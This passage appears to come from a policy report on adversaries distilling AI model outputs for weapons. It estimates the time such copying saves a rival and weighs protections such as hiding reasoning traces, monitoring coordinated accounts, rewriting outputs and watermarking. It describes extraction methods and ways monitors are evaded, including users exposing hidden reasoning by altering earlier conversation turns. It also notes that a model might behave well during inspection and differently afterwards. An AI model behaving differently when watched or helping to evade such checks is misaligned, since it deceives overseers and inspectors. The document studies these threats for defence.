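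If American companies shut off distillation for good, the effect on Chinese laboratories could provide another test of how much they depend on the outputs. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that some would suffer a temporary setback, with independent laboratories hurt more than big technology companies that have their own data. Elbaum's account implies a lasting gap. If the gap widened for a few months and then narrowed again, that would suggest the outputs had been helpful but not necessary. The test would be imperfect, because chip supplies will change at the same time and copiers will look for new ways to get access.

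Later procurement records could show what is holding the PLA back. Large repeat orders soon after a Chinese company releases a better model would suggest that the armed forces had been waiting for it. If companies release better models and the PLA keeps buying sensors, data links and trial software, the model was probably not the obstacle. Captured weapons would be the best evidence. An engineer who could read the weights from a downed drone might trace them to a public model, although a small recogniser's outputs are unlikely to identify its teacher model as readily as a chatbot's do.

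A useful test of Khlaaf and colleagues' claim about personal data would compare a commercial model with the records that a foreign intelligence service can already buy or steal. The claim would be much better supported if the model identified people or connections missing from those records and got most of them right.

### Who gains, and for which kind of weapon

On present evidence, the value of another model's outputs varies at least as much with the weapon as with the adversary.

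| Adversary | Machine that finds and strikes targets | Decision-support system | Cyber weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major power | Little | Some, mostly through its AI companies | Some, where its own models trail |
| Smaller state | Little, or some if it has unlabelled images | Little beyond a free model | Considerable from using a model, little from copying one |
| Armed group | Almost none | Almost none | Considerable from using a model, almost none from copying one |

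A major power can train its own target recognisers, and its target-finding machines are limited by sensor data, testing and production. The indirect route is most plausible for decision support, because that work is largely reading, summarising and planning, and China's AI companies want these abilities and supply the PLA. But even without American outputs, Chinese companies would have built models somewhat later that could give the PLA most of these abilities. The PLA already has skilled people for cyber operations, and the remaining gap appears narrow, judging by Zhipu's model.

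Open-weight models weaken the presumption that mid-sized states gain most from a foreign model's outputs. A smaller state can download a planning assistant, but it then lacks satellites and drone feeds. Outputs could still help a state that has its own drones and a large store of unlabelled thermal or radar images. If a foreign model could label these images well, its outputs would supply the missing labels, and free models might not be good enough to do the same.

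An armed group has little use for a million training examples and few data feeds for a command system to combine. Cyber attacks are different because a small group can use a model's answers directly. Ding and Anderson cite the security company CrowdStrike's finding that hackers used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. The House Homeland Security Committee report describes breaches at several large South Korean banks in late September and early October 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese open-source tool with a DeepSeek model. Public reports don't identify either set of attackers as an armed group, but an armed group could get the same tools and use them without distilling anything.

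## Fourth step: estimate the risk, with a worked example

Words such as "little" and "some" are good enough for comparing kinds of weapon. An officer who has to decide whether an output is worth protecting needs an estimate that other people can check. The most useful measure is the time that the outputs save the adversary:

time saved = date the weapon is ready by the adversary's best other route − date it is ready with the outputs

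This measure includes the marginal contribution and works for a drone, a planning tool or attack software. It also suits distillation, which, as Toner told senators, lets a developer speed up or skip some phases of building its own model.

Historians have judged atomic espionage in the same way. Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) reports the historian David Holloway's view that stolen secrets cut months or even years off the Soviet bomb programme, and the Federation of American Scientists mentions estimates of about two years. These estimates were still rough decades after the first Soviet test, so nobody should expect an estimate for a current rival's programme to be accurate to the week. The harm also depends on what happens during the time saved, and a gain of eight months matters much more if a war starts in that period.

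### A schedule with and without the outputs

Take the company that wants to train a recogniser for a strike drone on a public product's answers. Every figure in this example is invented. The company needs 12 months to build the recogniser alone, or four with the outputs. Another team is building the airframe at the same time, which takes 18 months. Integration takes six months and can't start until both parts are finished. The number of months until the weapon is ready is therefore

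*T* = max(*M*, *A*) + *I*

where *M* is the time for the model, *A* the time left on the airframe and *I* the time for integration.

| Situation | Best other route | With the outputs | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The airframe takes 18 months | max(12, 18) + 6 = 24 | max(4, 18) + 6 = 24 | 0 months |
| The airframe already exists | 12 + 6 = 18 | 4 + 6 = 10 | 8 months |
| The airframe exists, and an open-weight model would do the job in 5 months | 5 + 6 = 11 | 4 + 6 = 10 | 1 month |

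The company collects the same answers and trains the same model in all three rows. The rows differ in the rest of its programme and in what it could have downloaded. Other cases fall in between. For example, if the airframe needs another nine months, the weapon is ready in 15 months with the outputs instead of 18 without them, a saving of three months.

"Ready" has to mean the same performance in both columns. In the first row, the outputs free the recogniser team for eight months, which it might use to improve the recogniser. The schedule would not show that improvement unless the army also asked how long the company would have needed to reach the higher standard by its other route.

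Copying can also cause delays. If the copied model has inherited faults that add two months of trials, the time saved in the second row falls from eight months to six. In the third row, the company finishes a month later than it would have with the open-weight model.

### Attempt, access and success

The schedule assumes that the company tries to copy the model and succeeds. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) calculates risk as the frequency of an attack, times the probability that every step succeeds, times the harm. A threat statement about a single company can use a simpler version with three probabilities. Suppose there is a 0.6 chance that the company tries, a 0.7 chance that it then gets enough answers, and a 0.5 chance that those answers produce a usable recogniser. The chance of all three is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.21. If the airframe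 exists and no open-weight model is adequate, the expected saving is 0.21 × 8 months, or about 1.7 months.

The 1.7 months is an average of two outcomes, since the company saves either eight months or nothing. A commander should therefore see "a 21 percent chance of saving eight months" beside the average. The average also assumes that the company keeps its own project going in the meantime. If it pauses that work for four months, a failed copy sets it back by four months, and the expected saving drops to about 0.8 months.

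Changing one input at a time, and leaving the others as they were, shows which ones deserve more investigation.

| Input | Range tried | Expected saving, in months |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of an attempt | 0.4 to 0.8 | 1.1 to 2.2 |
| Probability of access | 0.5 to 0.9 | 1.2 to 2.2 |
| Probability of success | 0.3 to 0.7 | 1.0 to 2.4 |
| Time for the model with the outputs | 6 to 3 months | 1.3 to 1.9 |
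| Time for the model by the best other route | 5 to 12 months | 0.2 to 1.7 |
| Time left on the airframe | 18 to 0 months | 0 to 1.7 |

The airframe affects this result most, because it alone can reduce the saving to zero. The best other route comes second and changes the answer eightfold, while each probability changes it by a factor of about two. This order depends on the ranges used. An analyst who gave the probability of success a range of 0.1 to 0.9 would find that it mattered most.

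In practice the army won't know whether the airframe is finished or whether an open-weight model is good enough. Suppose it estimates a 50 percent chance that the airframe is finished, with 18 months of work left if it isn't, and a 60 percent chance that the open-weight model is good enough. If the two are independent, the chance that the outputs save eight months is 0.21 × 0.5 × 0.4, or about 4 percent, and the chance that they save one month is about 6 percent. The expected saving is then 0.4 months, or 12 days, less than a quarter of the figure that assumed the worst about both.

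Murray and colleagues go further and ask experts for their lowest, highest and best guesses for each input. A computer then draws thousands of combinations, which gives a spread of results. For six inputs and one adversary, a spreadsheet is probably enough.

### Where the inputs come from

The probability of an attempt has the best public evidence. The papers that Cheung collected support a high figure for a Chinese military supplier, but they are much weaker evidence of success. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, complains that accounts of Chinese AI mistake ambitions for achievements and resources for useful capabilities. An estimate would repeat that mistake if it gave a high probability of success based only on a tender. The two-team test is a much better source for the probability of success, and for the time the model takes with the outputs.

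Published figures on distillation are hard to convert into months saved. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) guesses, from evidence it treats as patchy, that distillation lets a developer get close to the best models with several times less computing, and that the reduction can be much larger for narrow abilities. But if the company spends most of its 12 months flying cameras over vehicles, training with less computing will hardly change the date.

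The published lag between open-weight and closed models needs similar care. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes how long ago the leader was where the follower is now from how long the follower will need to reach where the leader is now. Published lags usually measure the first, but the schedule needs the second, which is a forecast that depends on chips, talent and many other factors. A published lag of four months therefore doesn't justify entering "four months" in the row for the open-weight model.

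### Three systems compared

We can use the same reasoning to rank systems that an army already uses. The ranking below is based on judgement rather than measurement. It assumes the adversary is a mid-sized state that has drones and a store of unlabelled thermal images but would struggle to match the best models on its own.

| System | Help towards a weapon | Loss of secrets | Easier evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
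| Drone target recognition | Highest of the three: usually nothing, with a small chance of several months | Low, unless the enemy captures a drone | High: the enemy can arrange what the camera sees and watch the response |
| Decision-support system | Low: a free model can summarise and plan, and the answers don't supply live data | High: targets, stocks, and weaknesses that the model works out | Medium: planted reports can mislead it, but the enemy rarely sees the result |
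| Office assistant | Close to none: its skills have many substitutes | Medium to high: chat histories, playbooks and uploaded plans | Low: the enemy has little to evade |

The columns should stay separate, because an office assistant can rank last for proliferation and still be the system whose leak does the most damage that month. If the army scored each cell from 1 to 5 and added up the rows, the drone might get 3, 2 and 5 and the decision-support system 2, 5 and 3. Both would total 10, which would hide that the drone is easy to fool and that the decision-support system holds many secrets.

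The order also depends on the adversary. For a major power, decision support would probably move to the top of the first column.

### Common errors and how to spot them

**Counting queries.** Reports that make this error give numbers of accounts, prompts or tokens but no test of what the copied model can do. For example, CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) uses an estimate that the three campaigns Anthropic described yielded 150 to 400 billion tokens. It states that even if this were split three ways, each share would exceed the 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples used to train DeepSeek's R1 "by orders of magnitude". With an even split, each share would be about 8 to 21 times as large, or roughly one order of magnitude. The actual split was far from even. At the same number of tokens per exchange, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to between 1.5 and 3.8 billion tokens, less than R1's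 own set.

Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the source of the token estimate, says DeepSeek's share probably had a negligible effect, but the larger volumes could have helped the other two companies. It also calls quantity a crude measure, because training on a good teacher model's answers sometimes makes the student model worse. CNAS has a fair reason for relying on counts, since measuring the gain directly would require training a frontier model twice, with and without the copied data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. A recogniser small enough for a drone costs far less to train, so the army can afford to measure the gain directly.

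**One mistake is to ignore the best alternative.** An estimate does this when it describes what an adversary "could build" with the outputs but not what the adversary could build without them. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations of open-weight models still don't compare them systematically with existing tools.

Correcting this error carelessly can hide the combined effect of many small leaks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that small increases in marginal risk can add up to a large one over time. Ten leaks that each save a rival two weeks could together save it more than four months, if they shorten different parts of the critical work. Someone who judges each leak against an alternative that already includes the earlier leaks will call all ten minor. An army should therefore also keep a running total of the time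 saved since a fixed date.

**Assuming one adversary.** A report that makes this mistake gives a single number for "the adversary". Suppose the airframe already exists and no open-weight model is good enough. A major state saves no time, because it can build the recogniser by itself in four months. The company saves eight months. An armed group with nobody to train a model also saves no time, because its chance of success is close to zero. The average is 2.7 months, which is wrong for all three. Murray and colleagues sort attackers into five levels, from hobbyists to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Combining these levels with targets and methods gave them 560 combinations, from which they chose a few based on past cases and plausibility.

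**Treating benchmark scores as military performance is a mistake.** An estimate should cite field trials instead of leaderboards. Khlaaf and Myers West's *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* contrasts the use of benchmarks with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and have no test for vehicles in general. The choice of benchmark can also change an estimate greatly. In Epoch AI's figures, distilling DeepSeek's R1 into smaller models appeared to reduce the computing needed several-fold on a set of hard science questions and more than a hundredfold on competition mathematics.

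A benchmark can overstate or understate a model's ability. Replying to the White House memorandum, Lebovic (2026) argued in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that distilled models no longer consistently fall short of the originals, citing the cyber abilities of Z.AI's GLM 5.1. So an analyst can't mark down a copied model's score by a standard amount, and the army has to test the model on the task.

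**Never revising the estimate.** This one is easy to spot, because the document has no date or the date is old. The best alternative changes quickly, and measurements of it disagree:

| Source | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open-weight models, general ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight models, general ability | 4 months |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, several fields | About 8 months |
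| UK AI Security Institute, 2026 | Open-weight models, cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open-weight models, cyber tasks | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI's figures come from its *Open-weight models*. The British figure comes from The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The American figure comes from The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, which notes that an independent index shows a steadier gap than the US agency does. More recently, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* said Chinese models may lag by up to nine months, as the United States restricts chips and American companies make distillation harder.

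In the worked example, if the company's open-weight route slipped from five months to eight, the best other route would take 14 months instead of 11, and the outputs would save four months instead of one. An estimate made in the spring could therefore be four times too low by the autumn, even if nobody had leaked anything new.

### Do the numbers give false precision?

Multiplying several guesses gives a precise-looking number that is no better informed than the guesses themselves. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that forecasts of human extinction from AI are not justified well enough to guide policy, because forecasters have neither comparable past events nor a good theory to work from. A drone schedule is easier to justify, since engineers have built airframes and recognisers before and know roughly how long they take.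 But the objection does apply to some of the inputs. For example, nobody has records of enough similar companies to estimate how often they try to copy a model.

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, offers a way to show how much of a risk estimate reflects ignorance. Suppose you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, and one has a star and two are blank. The evidence supports a star on one side in six, which Lohn calls Belief. The three unseen sides could also have stars, so up to four sides in six could have one, which is Plausibility. A person asked for a single probability might say one in three, without telling the listener that half the die was unseen.

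The army can treat the company's chance of success in the same way. Suppose its tests give 0.2 in favour of success and 0.3 against, and leave 0.5 unknown. Belief is then 0.2 and Plausibility is 0.7. With the same chances of attempt and access as before, the chance that the outputs produce a usable recogniser lies between 8 and 29 percent. This range is less precise than the single estimate of 21 percent, but it reflects how much the army doesn't know. Lohn cautions that Belief and Plausibility don't always work as limits on a probability, especially when an analyst combines experts who disagree.

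Murray and colleagues argue the opposite, that numbers are useful because they can turn out to be wrong. Almost any outcome would fit a forecast that attacks will increase "significantly", but many would contradict a forecast of a tenfold increase. They also secretly altered three of 12 probabilities, along with the reasons given for them, before sending them to a cyber expert for review, and the expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but only one expert reviewed them, and catching a planted error is easier than knowing the right value.

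Even with better inputs, the estimate can be wrong because adversaries adapt. For this reason, the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) warns against treating the common formula, risk equals threat times vulnerability times consequence, as a literal equation. If the army halves the company's chance of access in the spreadsheet, the expected saving halves too, but the real company may move to another supplier's model.

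On balance the calculation is worth doing, mainly because it makes people write down the airframe and the alternative. The result should go to the commander as "probably nothing, with a small chance of several months", with the spreadsheet attached for anyone who wants to dispute it.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

Someone still has to decide whether a 4 percent chance is too high. Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI developers have been making such decisions themselves, although they profit from military sales. They draw on Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found nuclear risk analysis. Starr held that in a democracy the technologist's job ends with measuring the risk, and society decides how much to tolerate. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, based on the risks people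 accept in ordinary life. AI developers' safety frameworks, by contrast, use terms such as "large-scale catastrophe" without specifying a size.

The practical reply is that somebody has to choose a limit now, because armed forces are already using these systems and, as Khlaaf and Myers West concede, agreeing on a limit can take years or decades. Murray and colleagues are more permissive and expect decision-makers to compare estimates with limits set by regulators or developers. Developers also have information that no ministry has, such as query logs and how much their public and military models overlap.

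But that is an argument for making developers supply the numbers, which Starr would have agreed with, not for letting them choose the limit. Leaving the choice to generals isn't enough either, since Starr thought that military organisations give too little weight to risks to individuals. A minister who answers to a legislature could set a provisional limit, with a date for reviewing it. The limit on time saved would cover only the rival's progress. Khlaaf and Myers West worry most about the civilians an unreliable targeting system may kill, and a system can be too dangerous to use even if a rival learns nothing from it.

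Suppose the minister accepts at most a 5 percent chance that the outputs help a rival get its drone six months or more sooner. The analysts' estimate of 4 percent is just under that limit. If intelligence officers then learn that the airframe is finished, the estimate rises to about 8 percent, and the army has to act.

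## Fifth step: choose protections and test them

The army can realistically change only two of the inputs behind the 8 percent: the 0.7 chance that the company gets enough answers and the 0.5 chance that those answers produce a usable recogniser. It can't take back the rival's airframe or remove open-weight models from the internet. To get under the minister's limit of 5 percent, it must cut the 0.7 to below about 0.42 or the 0.5 to below about 0.30, or reduce both by smaller amounts. The developer must do most of this work because its public product supplies the answers.

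### Returning less

The owner can start by giving outsiders less to learn from, for example by returning labels without probability scores, though labels alone can be enough to copy a model. Cheng and colleagues copied a classifier of small colour photographs using only artificial queries. The best copy was right on about 87 percent of test pictures when the model returned full probabilities and 85 percent when it returned only labels. The two results come from different copying methods, with 20 million and 8 million queries respectively, so the difference doesn't measure how much the scores helped.

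Withholding scores also hinders the operator, who needs to know whether the model rates a vehicle as 51 or 99 percent likely to be a tank. The army can show the score on the operator's screen and leave it out of any video it transmits.

Hiding reasoning traces works better for some skills than for others. In school mathematics, a student that saw only final answers learned very little. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), students learned to carry out tasks on websites. A student trained on the teacher's full reasoning completed 41.5 percent of the tasks. One trained without it still completed 33.6 percent, probably because the teacher's clicks already show much of the method. Students trained on traces cut off after 500 or 250 characters did worse than the student given no reasoning, completing 31.0 and 26.8 percent. Copiers can also replace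 hidden reasoning with artificial reasoning. *TraceForge* (2026) reports that students trained on artificial reasoning have in some settings beaten students trained on the original traces.

Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a stricter version of this protection. Developers receive Claude's reasoning only in encrypted blocks, which their software sends back with each new message so the model can continue where it stopped. Some users exposed the reasoning by altering earlier parts of a conversation, so the interface now rejects a block if anything before it has changed. The rule covers every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, and accounts opened since 31 August 2026 on four other models. On four of the six models, a block also works only for the account that produced it or a linked one. If Anthropic bans a copier's account, the copier therefore can't move its collected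 conversations to a new one.

The change also affects honest developers. They may have to rewrite software that shortens long conversations or changes tools partway through them, and the stopgap of dropping old reasoning can use many more tokens. Anthropic gives no figure for how much copying the change has prevented.

For a military system, it is usually better to keep the traces on the network where the model runs, so that analysts can check them, and to leave them out of reports sent to others.

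### Limiting and verifying who may query

A limit on each account does little against a copier with thousands of accounts. The three campaigns that Anthropic described averaged about 670 exchanges per account, so a limit of 1,000 would not have affected the average account. A limit of 100 would have angered many programmers, and 24,000 accounts could still have collected 2.4 million answers, almost five times what the company in the example needs. *AI Model Extraction Attacks* (Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues, 2026), a study from the defence company Thales and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, concludes that in military systems, too, defences that assess each client separately fail when many clients act together.

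Verifying identities makes each account more expensive. At 670 queries per account, the company would need about 750 accounts. If checks raised the price of a usable account to $50, they would cost $37,500, nearly a fifth of its $200,000 budget. Anthropic has tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, the types fraudsters had exploited most. But resellers can spread the cost over many customers, and Just Security reports that they replaced banned accounts within hours.

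Verification works much better inside a military network, where every account belongs to a vetted person whom the network's owner can question. The remaining dangers are insiders and stolen logins.

### Detecting coordinated querying

If each account looks normal on its own, the provider has to compare accounts. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, tested how well this works when the provider can see only what people ask, not their payment details or network addresses. The monitor looked for groups of accounts whose questions were more alike than those of any ordinary group in past weeks. Khilar inserted simulated campaigns of 50 accounts into real chat traffic. In 17 weeks of traffic not used to design the monitor, it caught simple campaigns 86 to 100 percent of the time, with false alarms in about 2 percent of weeks. In earlier tests,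 monitors that judged accounts one at a time caught almost no campaigns.

The main weakness is that the monitor works poorly when copying accounts are a small share of the total. The 50 copying accounts made up at least 14 percent of each group Khilar tested, but they would make up 0.05 percent of a service with 100,000 accounts. At shares of 2.5 percent or less, no version of the monitor was both sensitive and reliable. Some campaigns may also look exactly like ordinary use, and a monitor that reads only the queries can't catch those. But every simulated campaign that escaped all the monitors gave its student at most 42 percent of the improvement that a detectable campaign gave.

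Honest testing can also set off the monitor for copying. When small groups of accounts ran a standard mathematics test through the model, they set it off in about four weeks out of five. An army that evaluates a commercial model from ten accounts should expect similar false alarms.

These limits make the method more promising for a supplier's test interface with 200 accounts than for a public chatbot. On a large service, it is more useful for extending an investigation once some accounts are known. When Khilar gave the monitor 30 percent of a campaign's accounts, it found 96 to 100 percent of all the accounts in the campaign, although this test assumed that the provider knew the campaign's size.

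### Altering outputs

A provider can also make its answers less useful for training other models while keeping them correct. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) used a second model to rewrite each reasoning trace before the user saw it. This lowered the accuracy of student models trained on the traces by up to 61.3 percent, while the teacher's accuracy stayed the same or improved. More capable students lost more accuracy, perhaps because they learned the faulty patterns better.

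Other methods have done more damage to the answers people read. *Answer-then-Edit* (2026) describes a common trade-off in which stronger protection makes answers less accurate and their language less natural. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) found that, under an early method, some traces switched language or filled up with meaningless fragments while the final answer stayed correct. Such a trace is useless to an intelligence analyst, who must judge whether the answer follows from the evidence, though it might be tolerable for someone who only wants the answer.

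Altering the scores an image model returns can make it harder to copy. Cheng and colleagues replaced their classifier with three different models trained to be hard to copy, and averaged their outputs. The copy's accuracy fell from 87 to 41 percent when the copier saw scores, and from 85 to 71 percent when it saw only labels. The defended classifier was slightly more accurate than the original, at 95.5 against 94.9 percent. However, the test images were tiny, and a small drone may not have enough computing power to run three models.

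### The advisory's advice to alter answers silently

The September advisory from the NSA, the FBI and CISA recommends that providers alter the answers they give to accounts they suspect of distillation. According to SecureWorld, the suggested changes are shallower reasoning, a different but correct line of reasoning, and variations in style. The provider would tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about the changes, but not the account holder, because a copier who knew would switch to another account.

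The operational argument for secrecy is sound, but the number of wrongly suspected users could be very large. Suppose a copier holds 50 of a service's 100,000 accounts, and the detector flags 90 percent of the copier's accounts and 1 percent of everyone else's. It would flag 45 copying accounts and about 1,000 innocent ones. The Next Web objects that wrongly flagged customers would get worse answers with no way to know. SecureWorld adds that any heavy user may wonder whether the advice is being applied to them, now that it is public.

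Soldiers and analysts are especially likely to look suspicious. Anthropic names heavy volume in a few areas and highly repetitive prompts as hallmarks of distillation, and an analyst who asks the same question about 5,000 satellite images fits both. If the provider then shortens the model's reasoning, the analyst may miss a launcher or mistake a school bus for a troop carrier, and a later investigation would find nothing wrong with the model. Silent changes could also spoil the army's tests, since its testers would measure a weaker or stronger model than the one its units use.

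Of the three suggested changes, giving a different correct explanation or using another style does an innocent user little harm, so a provider can reasonably make those changes in secret. Shallower reasoning can change a user's decision, so a provider that wants to reduce quality should say so and offer a way to appeal. Contracts for government accounts should rule out all secret changes, because the provider knows who these customers are and can call a security officer instead. Contractors and allied units with ordinary commercial accounts would not be covered, so the army should tell them to register or to keep operational work off those accounts.

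### Marking outputs

Marks can help to prove copying, though they don't prevent it. Ma and colleagues also used rewritten traces to plant an unusual association between a trigger phrase and a response. A student trained on the traces learns the association, and the owner can test a suspect model by sending it the trigger. A few queries were enough to detect the association, with essentially no false alarms. The student can learn it because it appears in the text, unlike the hidden backdoor that students barely learned. *CREDIT* (2026) proposes an ownership check with a mathematical guarantee and tests it on copies made by distillation and by random querying.

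To detect a mark, someone still has to query the suspect model. That is easy if a Chinese company sells the model or publishes its weights, and almost impossible if it runs on a closed military network. To test a recogniser inside an enemy drone, the army would first have to capture the drone. Marks are therefore most useful against the indirect route through commercial companies, where they could supply evidence for sanctions. They should be kept out of answers that military staff read, because an analyst could misinterpret a planted phrase.

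### Protecting the military version

Everything so far concerns the shared base model. The army can also keep what it adds to the model out of the public product by using separate computers and separate copies of the weights, and by banning the use of military prompts or data to train commercial models.

The Intercept (2026) reports that four Pentagon agreements with AI companies provide for two-way information sharing, and that the companies may receive test datasets for military uses and briefings on missions and threats. If a company tuned its next public model to do well on those tests, it would leak military skills into a product that anyone can query. No source shows that this has happened. The contract can prevent it by limiting the datasets to testing, but the company's engineers would then have less information for making improvements the army may want.

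Separation matters inside the government as well. An expert quoted by Fortune warned that "compartmentalization goes out the window" if one assistant learns all of an agency's secrets. A separate model for each compartment would be safer but more expensive, and each would learn from less data.

A second recogniser held in reserve until a war protects against evasion, and against copying only for as long as it stays hidden.

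For devices that an enemy may capture, the usual measures are to encrypt the stored weights and to erase the key if someone opens the case. These add cost and make repairs harder, and a fault could erase the model while friendly forces still have the device. They also don't block every attack. Zhao and colleagues report that attackers can learn about a model on a small device from its electromagnetic signals or the timing of its memory. There is no good public evidence on how long a military drone would resist a well-equipped laboratory. A cheaper precaution is to load only what the mission needs, so that a drone sent to find radar vehicles doesn't carry the ability to recognise everything else.

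### Elbaum's proposal to buy time

Elbaum accepts that rivals will distil each public model and proposes to give the armed forces a head start. The Pentagon's AI office would place liaison staff inside the leading companies to learn about new abilities months before release. If they saw an important one, the Pentagon would negotiate a period of exclusive military access. The National Security Council would provide legal cover for the delay by designating the model a matter of "strategic overmatch", and the government would pay the company for lost revenue. An executive order already provides for early federal access to some models for up to 30 days, but that access is voluntary and meant for security checks.

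Elbaum argues that even if a rival starts collecting a model's answers within days of its public release, the United States should be launching the next model by the time the rival has copied and deployed that one, because companies release new frontier models every four to six months. Elbaum also wants the Pentagon to use the time to tune models on fresh data from the field, with automatic checks that updates haven't broken anything.

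Other evidence suggests that access to models isn't what holds the Pentagon back. An official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the department had recently integrated a version of Gemini within four days of its commercial release, though "integrated" may mean only that staff could open it in a browser. If connecting a model to weapons and sensors takes a year, two months of exclusive access would still bring the finished system forward by at most two months. The agreements The Intercept describes already give the Pentagon access to the companies' best models and advice on frontier AI, so liaison staff would add less than Elbaum implies.

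The proposal has drawbacks for others too. Elbaum acknowledges that a company that delays a release may lose customers and staff to competitors. The delay would not bind foreign developers, and The Philadelphia Inquirer notes that the government's review process exempts open models, including many Chinese ones. Exclusive access would also have soldiers using a model before millions of ordinary users had found its faults. This is a serious problem because, as Elbaum concedes, military testing can't keep up with the current pace of updates.

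The liaison staff are worth trying, because they cost little and could also tell the army how much its version shares with the public one. The exclusive period is harder to justify, except perhaps for cyber abilities, where defenders can use a few weeks to repair their systems.

### Sharing indicators between companies

If a copier spreads its queries over several providers, each provider sees only some of them. By April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun to share information for detecting adversarial distillation, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. Anthropic also passes technical indicators to cloud companies and the authorities. This sharing could matter a great deal because, given Khilar's result, if one company identifies a third of a campaign's accounts, others may be able to find the rest.

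The advisory calls for more sharing and, as quoted by MeriTalk, a response that includes allied nations. But it doesn't name anyone to organise the exchange or explain what legal protection the competing companies would have. The White House had promised in April to share information and support coordination, a response that Lawfare found underwhelming. An army should make the modest request that its suppliers report any campaign aimed at an ability that appears in one of its threat statements.

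### Sanctions and bills

Technical measures make copying harder but don't punish it. Just Security proposes penalties in three phases. The Commerce Department would first put DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax on the Entity List, so American companies would need a licence to export to them. An emergency order would then stop American cloud companies from supplying the three companies with computing for training, and penalise the resellers and individual engineers involved. If the copying continued, the government would block the three companies from doing business with Americans.

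The case of Zhipu (Z.AI) gives some reason to doubt that listing a company stops it from extracting model outputs. Just Security notes that the Commerce Department listed Zhipu in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's armed forces. The agencies nevertheless accuse it of extracting billions of tokens from American models by mid-2026. Listing made it harder for Zhipu to buy chips but evidently didn't cut off its access to those models. Just Security also warns that China could retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals.

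The US government has so far only threatened to act against distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote on 23 July that sanctions and listings would be "on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation that amounts to theft. Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) also reports that Chinese officials, at talks that month, defended distillation as a standard technique and made no firm commitments. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) found in October that the US government had listed no company over distillation. Hansen (2026) was still urging it to list companies in mid-November, in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*.

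Hansen also urged Congress to pass the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which Representative Bill Huizenga proposed in April. The bill would have the government identify Chinese and Russian organisations that copy American models and consider sanctions against them. Another bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, dates from 22 October. It would have NIST work with industry to define distillation attacks and develop voluntary standards for stopping them, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*. A definition would help the Pentagon, because section 1512 doesn't provide one. But the bill sets no deadline for finishing the standards and was still in committee when MeriTalk reported on it.

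Both bills will lapse when the new Congress takes office in January unless the current one passes them first. Their provisions could also be added to the year-end defence bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push from both parties to add stricter export controls to that bill, though those controls concern chips.

In the army's estimate, sanctions would mainly reduce the 0.6 chance that the company tries at all. They could deter a company that sells abroad, but a weapons bureau already under sanctions would lose little from new ones.

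### Inspecting a military model without giving it away

These protections all limit what outsiders can see, which conflicts with arms control because it depends on inspection. If states ever agree that an autonomous weapon must refuse certain targets or wait for human approval, inspectors will want to test how the model behaves. Every test is a query, and some inspectors may work for a rival that could learn from the model's outputs.

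Earlier treaties could rely on physical measurements. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* describes how inspectors under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty measured neutrons to distinguish two Soviet missiles with identical first stages, only one of which the treaty banned. A model's weights give off no such signal, and researchers can't yet reliably use them to predict what the model will do. A model may also behave well during an inspection and differently afterwards.

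To show with 95 percent confidence that a model breaks a rule in fewer than one case in 1,000, inspectors need about 3,000 trials without a violation. If they could keep the model's answers, they would have 3,000 labelled examples. Using these to build a recogniser would save their own experts only about 50 hours of labelling. The examples would be much more useful for fooling the model, because the inspectors would learn which disguises work.

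Several methods could reduce what inspectors learn:

- **Reporting only the total.** Both sides agree on the test cases, a sealed computer on the owner's territory runs them, and inspectors receive a single result, such as no violations in 3,000 trials. They don't see individual answers.
- **Fingerprinting the weights.** The owner publishes a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the weights. Changing one weight changes the string, but nobody can work backwards from it to the model. Inspectors can later check that a fielded weapon contains the model they tested.
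- **Proving the result.** With a zero-knowledge proof, the owner can show that the model with that hash produced the reported result without revealing its weights. This takes far more computing than running the model, so it is more practical for a small recogniser than for a large language model.
- **Measuring computing.** Help Net Security suggests tracking how much computing each country uses for military AI, much as inspectors track nuclear material. This reveals almost nothing about any model, but it would miss a small drone recogniser.

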